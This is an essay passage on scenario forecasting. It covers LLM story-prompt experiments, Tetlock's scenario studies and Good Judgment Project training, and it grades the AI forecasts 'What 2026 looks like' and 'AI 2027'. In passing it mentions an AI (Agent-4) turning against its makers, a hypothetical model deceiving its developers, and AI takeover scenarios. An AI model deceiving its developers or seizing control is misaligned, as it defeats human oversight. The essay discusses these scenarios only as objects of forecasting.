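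The team also drafted the story from beginning to end, but by the time Alexander rewrote the text, everyone knew what Agent-4 would do. Fischhoff's students found different facts relevant once they knew who had won, and knowing the ending could similarly affect which early incidents an honest editor keeps. To check for this, someone could show the chapters up to early 2027 to readers who haven't seen the rest and ask what happens next. If nearly all of them guessed that the AI would turn against its makers, the chapters probably contain more foreshadowing than real life offers.

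### Asking a language model for stories from the future

In 2023 the economists Pham and Cunningham tested whether a language model forecasts better when it writes as though the future had already happened (*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, 2024). They asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training data officially ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. A direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. A story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times.

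| Award and actual winner | ChatGPT-4 correct, direct prompt | ChatGPT-4 correct, story prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from getting ChatGPT-4 to give an answer, since a scene that ends with an announcement requires a name. Asked directly about Best Actor, it gave no prediction in almost half the trials and several names in another 26%. When it chose one person, it chose Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times, so it was right in 73% of those cases. But refusals don't explain all of the improvement. For Best Actress, Chastain was only about 22% of the single names that ChatGPT-4 gave to the direct prompt, and the story prompt raised her to 42% of all trials.

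Making the model commit to an answer didn't always improve its predictions. Given the story prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons Best Supporting Actor in 83% of trials and Kotsur, the actual winner, in only two. Similarly, a human forecaster writing a story must choose one outcome and describe it as fact, however unsure she is.

The economists also asked for monthly inflation figures, but both models refused every direct request. ChatGPT-4 did give figures when it wrote a speech for Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, looking back from October 2022. On average, those figures were closer to what American consumers had expected than to actual inflation. Telling the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them less accurate.

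The obvious worry is leakage, meaning that the answers were already in the model's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that an official cutoff date does not rule this out, partly because developers may add newer material during later training. For example, GPT-4o denied knowledge of any 2023 meeting between presidents Biden and Xi until they told it that its cutoff was a month later than the official one. It then gave the correct date, 15 November, though they accept that this might have been a guess based on earlier news. If stories work in a similar way, they could be drawing out facts that the model learned in training but would not normally reveal. Training data can also stop before the official cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the American central-bank documents in one open model's training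 data ended a year before its stated cutoff.

Pham and Cunningham checked for leakage by asking about unpredictable things, such as lottery numbers and the 2022 college basketball champions, and both models failed. For the July 2024 version of *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* they also repeated the experiment with models trained on newer data. Accuracy rose, in many cases to 100%, which suggests that the 2023 models had not been trained on most of the coverage. But this second check reveals little about the three awards where the story prompt had already scored 97% or more, because accuracy could hardly rise further. The poor result for *CODA* is better evidence against leakage, since a list of winners in the training data would have included it too.

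Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) warns that a model can avoid mentioning later events in its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from knowing them, much as Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an outcome they had read about. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) adds that models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date.

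A cleaner test uses events that happened after training had ended. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 334 questions from July to September 2024 from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the same news summaries for both kinds of prompt. The story prompt asked for a conversation between two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, on the day the answer became known. Lu scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that occurs scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

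The story prompt did worse for 11 of the 12 models. The score of OpenAI's o3, the best model with direct prompts, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, stories did worse for 10 of the 12. The direct prompt also told the model to weigh factors for and against and to give a range first, which may have helped by itself, and the models are more than a year old. Even so, the test covered much more than five awards and some economic statistics, and it gives little reason to think that stories generally improve a model's forecasts.

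Lu had to tell the models firmly that the two forecasters, Silver and Tetlock, are never wrong. Without that instruction, the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the two discover that their prediction has failed and sigh about it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had described a similar problem with GPT-3.5, which seemed to treat text about the future as fiction and to write it from the viewpoint of someone today. That impression came from only a few examples. If newer models do the same, someone who asks a chatbot for a history of 2030 may get a version of the stories people already tell about 2030, with the same good-story bias.

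## Scenario exercises tested against probability forecasts

Psychologists have also tested how scenarios affect human forecasters, with results that seem to conflict. Political experts gave inconsistent and apparently less accurate forecasts after working through detailed scenarios, but volunteers who took a short course in scenario thinking became slightly more accurate. Philip Tetlock took part in both lines of research.

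### Imagining the break-up of Canada

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected experts' forecasts on politics and economics for almost 20 years. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government losing power, keeping it or growing stronger. On average, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, tended to be more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea.

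Consultants sell scenario exercises as a remedy for this kind of overconfidence. They ask managers to imagine futures they would normally dismiss and to work out what could bring them about. If the exercises work, they should make hedgehogs think more like foxes. Tetlock tested this by asking some of his experts to imagine possible futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the Canadian exercise. The experts first gave probabilities for whether the country would break up, and these added up to 100%, as they should. They then judged a larger set of branching scenarios, which combined election wins for Quebec's separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of ill feeling. Only one of these futures could happen, but the experts' probabilities for them added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to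 209%.

This is the unpacking effect on a large scale. In Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that as the stories get more specific, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". An expert picturing Alberta drawing closer to the United States isn't also picturing the many dull ways Canada might stay together.

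Foxes' forecasts seem to have suffered more because foxes took each story seriously. A hedgehog who is sure that Quebec will never leave Canada can dismiss every scenario in which it does. According to Caplan, the exercise affected foxes most when they specialised in the country concerned, perhaps because they could think of convincing details for almost any path. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of the status quo, and that more detail made it worse.

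### Why rescaling doesn't undo the damage

The usual remedy is to divide each probability by the total so that they add up to 100% again. For example, if an expert's answers added up to 158% after the exercise, each would be divided by 1.58.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | After rescaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canada stays whole | 80% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest stays together | 15% | 47% | 30% |
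| Quebec leaves, the rest breaks up | 5% | 32% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure from the previous column divided by 1.58. The new probabilities add up to 100%, but the expert now gives Quebec's departure a 50% chance, up from 20%. Her original estimate of how likely Canada is to stay whole hardly changed, and its share fell only because she raised the other two outcomes so much.

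If Canada stays whole, rescaling makes her Brier score much worse. The original version of the score adds up the squared gap between forecast and result for every possible outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. (On a yes-or-no question, that is twice the score from the version Lu used to test language models.) Her first forecast scores (0.80 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.065, and her rescaled forecast scores (0.50 − 1)² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38.

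Something similar happened to Tetlock's foxes. When he pointed out that forecasters' probabilities didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their estimates from before the exercise, while foxes tended to keep the proportions they had arrived at during it. Collins reports that this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

The finding about accuracy is weaker than the one about inconsistency. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, but the evidence on accuracy, which LeCompte calls limited, depends on how a few cases turned out. Canada stayed whole, but in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected separation by only about one percentage point. If Quebec had left and the rest of Canada had stayed together, the invented expert's first forecast would have scored 1.365 and her rescaled one 0.78, so the exercise would have seemed to help her. An exercise that makes people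 expect more change will seem to make their forecasts worse wherever little changes.

The one benefit Tetlock found was that scenario exercises about the past reduced hindsight bias in both foxes and hedgehogs, who then remembered their own forecasts somewhat more accurately. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and the excess was again largest among the foxes.

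### Forty-five minutes of training

The other body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence services' research agency began in 2011. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

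*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that the project ran on its own volunteers. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of three kinds of training and one of three ways of working: alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. Each of the nine groups had about 177 people.

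Scenario training taught people to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. A third of the volunteers had no training.

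Mellers and colleagues used the original Brier score, in which lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average first-year scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
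|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
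| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, people with scenario training did better than those with no training, but worse than those with probability training. If the two courses were equally good, a gap this large between them would appear by chance about 3% of the time. These comparisons account for people choosing which questions to answer, but the raw scores in the table don't, so small differences there may mean little.

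Scenario training helped most in the first week, when it improved scores by 0.03 to 0.06. Halfway through the time a question was open, it made almost no difference. Perhaps thinking of more possibilities is most useful while there is little news to go on. By the last week, being in a team made a bigger difference than scenario training. Untrained people in teams scored 0.22, while people with scenario training who worked alone scored 0.29.

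Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) looked again at the same year in *Developing expert political judgment* and found no advantage for probability training. They counted fewer individual forecasters, all of whom had attempted more than 30 questions.

| Training | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 152 | 0.42 | n/a |
| Probability | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Scenario | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |

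The choice of forecasters probably explains much of the difference. In the results from Mellers and colleagues, the two kinds of training also produced similar results among people who worked alone, except in the middle period. Probability training had a more consistent advantage among people who could see one another's forecasts. Both papers report that scenario training beat no training, but they describe the same tournament year, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

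The project tested scenario training by itself for only one year, because it then merged the two courses. Trained forecasters went on beating untrained ones by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years, but no one can tell how much of that came from scenarios. There is a hint in data from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events had an average score of 0.17, against 0.40 for those explained by wildcards and accidents. But people may use past cases when a question is easy and wildcards when it is hard, in which case the principles themselves would explain little of the gap.

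### Why the two sets of results differ

Tetlock's experts judged one elaborate story after another about a single country, while the project's volunteers learned a general way of thinking in a course that warned them about the same mistakes Tetlock had seen his experts make. The warnings probably had some effect. Chang and colleagues didn't isolate which parts of the training worked, so the benefit of "scenario training" might have come more from the warnings than from the scenarios.

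The questions also differed. The tournament questions were precisely worded and stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores. Questions about a country's future leave much more room for a good story, and forecasters may wait years for an answer.

On these points, someone forecasting AI takeoff looks more like Tetlock's experts than like the volunteers. She is often a specialist, and the stories she considers are long and detailed and nearly always involve enormous change. If she is also open-minded, she is the kind of person the Canadian exercise misled most. This extrapolates from Canada and Japan to AI, but it suggests a simple precaution. She could write down her probabilities before and after working through any scenarios, checking each time that they add up to 100%. If her numbers have changed, she should be able to name the fact or argument that led her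 to change them.

Probability training doesn't prevent every surprise. One tournament question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, as bad as a constant forecast of 15%, and untrained individuals did slightly better at 1.31. This one unlucky question is a poor reason to prefer scenarios, because a writer who might have thought of the stabbing would also have thought of many clashes that never took place.

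### Wider ranges and business decisions

Management researchers have mostly measured effects of scenario exercises other than accuracy. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which working through several scenarios generally led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. For example, a manager who was 90% sure that a superhuman coder would arrive between 2027 and 2032 might widen her range to 2027 to 2045. The wider range is better if her first one was too narrow, as people's ranges usually are. But a range can also become too wide to be useful, and its width alone doesn't show which has happened.

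Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that reading scenarios could make people more confident in their forecasts, even when conflicting scenarios led them to give wider ranges. A company's directors might therefore give wider ranges after a scenario workshop but be less willing to question their forecasts.

In 2019, Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal came closer to testing real decisions by studying forecasts of demand for a product and choices about how much to make. They found that giving people optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could make both the forecasts and the production choices worse. Deciding how much to make is a routine problem with plenty of past data, so the result may not apply to a decision that nobody has faced before, but it does count against the idea that scenarios are harmless extra information.

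### Turning a scenario into questions

Tetlock didn't give up on scenarios despite his results. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue that scenarios and probability forecasts have opposite faults. Their example is RAND's set of four futures for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. These cover almost every possibility, so they give a government little idea of what to do. A good forecaster can estimate the probability that a naval skirmish will kill two Americans by December, but the government can't learn from that estimate how dangerous China will be in 20 years.

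Scoblic and Tetlock propose using clusters of questions to connect scenarios with probability forecasts. Analysts write the scenarios first, then look for events in the next few years that would be more likely in one scenario than in the others. For a scenario in which China triumphs, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. One answer means little, but if most of the forecasts move in the same direction, the government has a reason to reconsider its strategy.

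Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. *Future Indices*, from the Washington think tank CSET, quotes Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic as saying that this precision "precludes asking 'big' questions". A cluster is a set of small questions meant to help answer a big one.

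Short-term questions are also easier to forecast. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance about five years ahead, though he still thought it worth looking for early signs of a scenario. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell faster over longer ranges on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter range. If the same is true of AI, experts' results on questions about next year should give some idea of how far to trust their longer-range forecasts.

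The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has developed a related method called conditional trees and applied it to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Experts suggest events that would change their minds about a distant outcome, and the most informative of these become the branches of a tree. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that humans lose control of AI by 2050 at 10%. She gives one event a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would therefore change her estimate by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Another event has a 50% chance, but would only change her estimate to 11% or 9%, an average of one point. The first event belongs in the tree, even though the second might get more attention in the news.

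### Three questions about one branch point

Question clusters could also be written for the committee's vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. "Will AI companies act responsibly?" fails the clairvoyance test, but an analyst in October 2026 could replace it with these three questions:

1. Before 1 July 2027, will the US Justice Department charge anyone with stealing the weights of a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind on China's behalf?
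2. Before 1 January 2028, will any of those companies publish a statement that it has stopped all internal use of its most capable model for at least 30 days, and give evidence that the model deceived its developers as the reason?
3. On 1 January 2028, will a federal law be in force that lets a US agency order an AI company to stop using a model internally?

The theft question is about the pressure to race, the halt question is about the company's own choice, and the law question is about who gets to decide. The wording matters because without "publish a statement", for example, forecasters could argue for months about whether a company had really stopped and why.

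Suppose the analyst thinks the race and slowdown paths are equally likely and, for simplicity, ignores all others. She puts the chance of a published halt at 30% on the slowdown path and 5% on the race path. The overall chance of a halt is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%. If a halt happens, the probability of the slowdown path rises to 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.35 / 0.825, or about 42%, because she thought a halt was unlikely on either path.

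She can learn something before 2028. If good forecasters raise the chance of a halt from 17.5% to 30% next spring, she can reweight the two results to get about 55% (0.30 × 86% + 0.70 × 42%). That is a small change, as it should be for one question. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the main advantage over just watching for events.

The question about theft is hard to settle reliably, and many questions about AI companies would have the same problem. A successful spy might never be caught, and the government might keep a theft secret, so a "no" could mean that nothing was stolen or that nobody announced it. Much of what matters in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, where outside forecasters can't see it. Questions about published documents and laws are easier to settle, but the answers may not show what a company decided.

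## Dated AI scenarios checked against events

Scoblic and Tetlock want forecasters to agree in advance on what will count as a yes answer to a forecasting question. Scenario writers seldom do this, so anyone who grades *What 2026 looks like* or *AI 2027* must decide which sentences were predictions and how much credit to give a near miss.

### The 2021 story

*What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted more than a year before ChatGPT came out, describes text-predicting programs becoming chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents made of several models working together. AI companies took roughly these steps in roughly this order. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an *Asterisk* interview by Collier (2026), Kokotajlo said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was and had been lucky with the exact years.

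| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | Close: xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| AI assistants become useful | 2026 | They did |
| US restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
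| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Factories opened late and the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into political territories | 2024–2026 | Little sign of it |

Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda are the biggest miss because they take up so much of the story. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but also that the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. That is possible, but the prediction can't count as a success if no one can tell whether it came true.

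Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world, and the chip factories are evidence for her view. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. But by 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, so he had been too pessimistic about self-driving cars as well as too optimistic about chip factories.

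Choosing which forecast to grade can be difficult when the forecaster has revised it. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo expected companies to train chatbots to deny having feelings, and then customer pressure to lead to more interesting answers. In October 2023 he predicted instead that the companies would resist that pressure. By 2026 Anthropic was avoiding the standard denial, so the original forecast was probably more accurate than the revision. Kokotajlo told Collier that the original had been partly right.

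*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) comes closest to an outside audit. It selects 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scores each 2 if right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if wrong.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

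These totals correct an addition error in the original table. The post also reports an average score of 1.43 out of 2, but its counts give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35, or about 1.34.

Getting 54% of such claims right is impressive for a forecast made in 2021, but it falls short of the reputation the forecast later gained. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote "He got it all right" before admitting to a few exceptions. Accuracy also fell each year, as expected when each chapter builds on the one before.

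The author spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Lifland commented on the scores, and the author changed several in response, so the audit isn't fully independent. Some items were vague, such as "the hype is building" in 2022. The author also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5 and multiplied this by its correctness score, so a near miss on a very hard prediction earns 5 points and a direct hit on an easy one earns 2. Bold forecasters do well on this scale because a wrong answer loses no points, however bold it was.

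A different grader could easily reach a different total. The audit lists "We don't see anything substantially bigger" (about the models of 2024) among the story's most impressive predictions. Collier counted the same sentence as a miss because companies trained some bigger models that year. The audit also includes grades by an AI model, o3-mini, for the 2022 and 2023 predictions. These differed from the author's grades by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale, though o3-mini couldn't search the web.

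The audit ends with 2024. The main review of the story's last two years is Collier's interview, in which Kokotajlo largely assesses his own predictions. He never published the most contentious chapter, on 2027, and later said that his unfinished draft of it included an AI takeover. The story's good record therefore comes entirely from the years before anything extraordinary was due to happen.

### How the *AI 2027* team measures pace

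*AI 2027* contains more numbers, and its authors planned to use them later to estimate how fast the real world was moving along the scenario's detailed trajectory, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (12 February 2026) expresses the result as a pace. A pace of 1 means events are happening as fast as in the scenario, and a pace of 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

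Take the value of the leading company. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. It therefore took six months to cover two and a half months of the story, a pace of 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42. (The team's own figure was 0.44.)

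| Measure | Prediction | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A central path from the team's 2025 model | About as predicted | 1.04 |
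| Speed-up of AI software research by AI | A steady rise in 2025 | Far below the predicted level | 0.17 |

Compute was mostly on pace, although the team doubted that anyone had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Overall, the team estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace.

That estimate depends on the averaging method. The team first averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern compute. The team sensibly gave compute less weight because it is much less sure what a given amount of compute can achieve than how much companies will have. But a reader who averaged the predictions directly could report that *AI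 2027* was nearly on schedule.

The research speed-up scored lowest mostly because AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers at the beginning of 2025, and less because it misjudged how fast that help would grow. It has since lowered that estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it originally thought AI made research 20% faster in April and would make it 40% faster by December, but now thinks the true figures were 2% and 22%. The gain is still 20 percentage points, as predicted. Measured from the original starting point, though, the speed-up has risen only from 20% to 22%, which is 2 of the predicted 20 points, or a pace of 0.1.

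The team then converted the pace into dates. If takeoff fills all of 2027, it starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the team moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Forecasts that lengthened and then shortened

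The authors' own forecasts changed over the same period, as Kokotajlo's medians show.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
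| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather have only AIs than only the world's best human researchers. These milestones differ from AGI, so the table shows the direction in which his views changed better than the exact size of each change.

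Lifland's forecast reversed direction in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moving earlier by a similar amount. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They also added two ways of predicting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. The August update also graded *AI 2027* again and put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

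On 10 November the team announced a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Everyone on the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They had written the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

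METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 (1.3^0.8) at the low end of METR's range and about 2.4 (3^0.8) at the high end. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's overall pace is already about 1.25 times normal in early 2026, so the world would be months behind the story at the low end and far ahead of it at the high end.

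The grades from February, August and November aren't directly comparable. In February the team combined several kinds of measure, and the research speed-up scored worst. In November it used only a new estimate of the speed-up. AI probably did start helping researchers much more during 2026, but some of the jump from "65% of the pace" to "five months ahead" comes from the change in measures.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what AI companies had been saying for months. That criticism applies to the whole table above. New evidence should change a forecast, but forecasters whose median moves about three years later and most of the way back within two years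 are responding strongly to each new piece of evidence.

The exception for deliberate slowdowns also makes the November forecast harder to grade. Eight days after that forecast, the AI Futures Project published a proposal for slowing AI development. If governments or companies adopt something like it and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

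### Easy items and hard ones

The authors chose the measures, wrote the predictions and did the grading. They were open about this, published their spreadsheet, and arguably graded the research speed-up too harshly. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found a similar mixture of accuracy and delay. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, AI did not pass the score predicted for August 2025 until 3 October. Even this result required judgment, because the score came from a revised version of the test that the check's author considered interchangeable with the original.

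Self-grading matters more for the statements without numbers, most of which AI Futures Project judged to be on pace. *AI 2027* predicted that advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025 would emphasise personal errands such as ordering a burrito. As evidence for this, AI Futures Project cited a promotional animation in which ChatGPT's agent books a trip on Expedia. The scenario also described coding agents taking instructions through Slack or Teams. AI Futures Project didn't think this had become especially common but counted the prediction as correct in spirit. It also admitted that its description of how companies write rules for their models was already true when *AI 2027* came out.

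The team recorded a clear miss about competition. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while the real gap was about zero to two months. The size of the lead affects the plot far more than whether AI agents can order burritos, but a count of correct sentences gives both equal weight.

Averaging can also hide large differences between measures. The team's score of about 80% for money was the mean of two very different results: valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted pace and revenue at roughly 116%. Valuations also jump when a company raises money, so the valuation score depends on how recently that happened. By the spring of 2026, Lifland thought valuations were about on schedule.

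Revenue is the scenario's clearest numerical success. In the story, the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled to a full year, had grown from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about $58 billion in December. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

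None of this tests *AI 2027*'s most disputed claim, that AI research will speed itself up in a runaway feedback loop during 2027. The time horizon score of 1.04 is on schedule, but being on schedule in the first year is almost no evidence about which of the two curves in the team's original model is right. After 11 months, the superexponential curve, on which each doubling is quicker than the last, puts the horizon at about 95 minutes, and the exponential curve puts it at about 82 minutes. That difference is hard to measure, even though the two curves later lead to completely different futures.

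METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is the first evidence here that bears directly on the disputed claim, because it concerns AI accelerating AI research at a real company. But it is a rough estimate for one company, and a speed-up that has reached 1.7 could keep growing or level off as other bottlenecks limit it.

### Compared with probability forecasts and trend lines

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so this comparison isn't independent of the scenario's authors either.

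| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
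| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey and the scenario both overestimated how fast SWE-bench scores would rise. On revenue, the scenario was about 10% too low for one company, while the survey's median was 47% too low for three. The scenario had an advantage, though, because it came out some months later, whereas survey participants saw an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024.

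Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score on the yes-or-no scale is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but the results don't suggest that probability forecasters predicted 2025 much better than the scenario writers did.

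The participants were an unusual group, in that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then, but chance could explain the gap. People who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive can make equally good forecasts for the next year, so accurate predictions about 2025 don't support *AI 2027*'s view of 2027 much more than they support a slower one.

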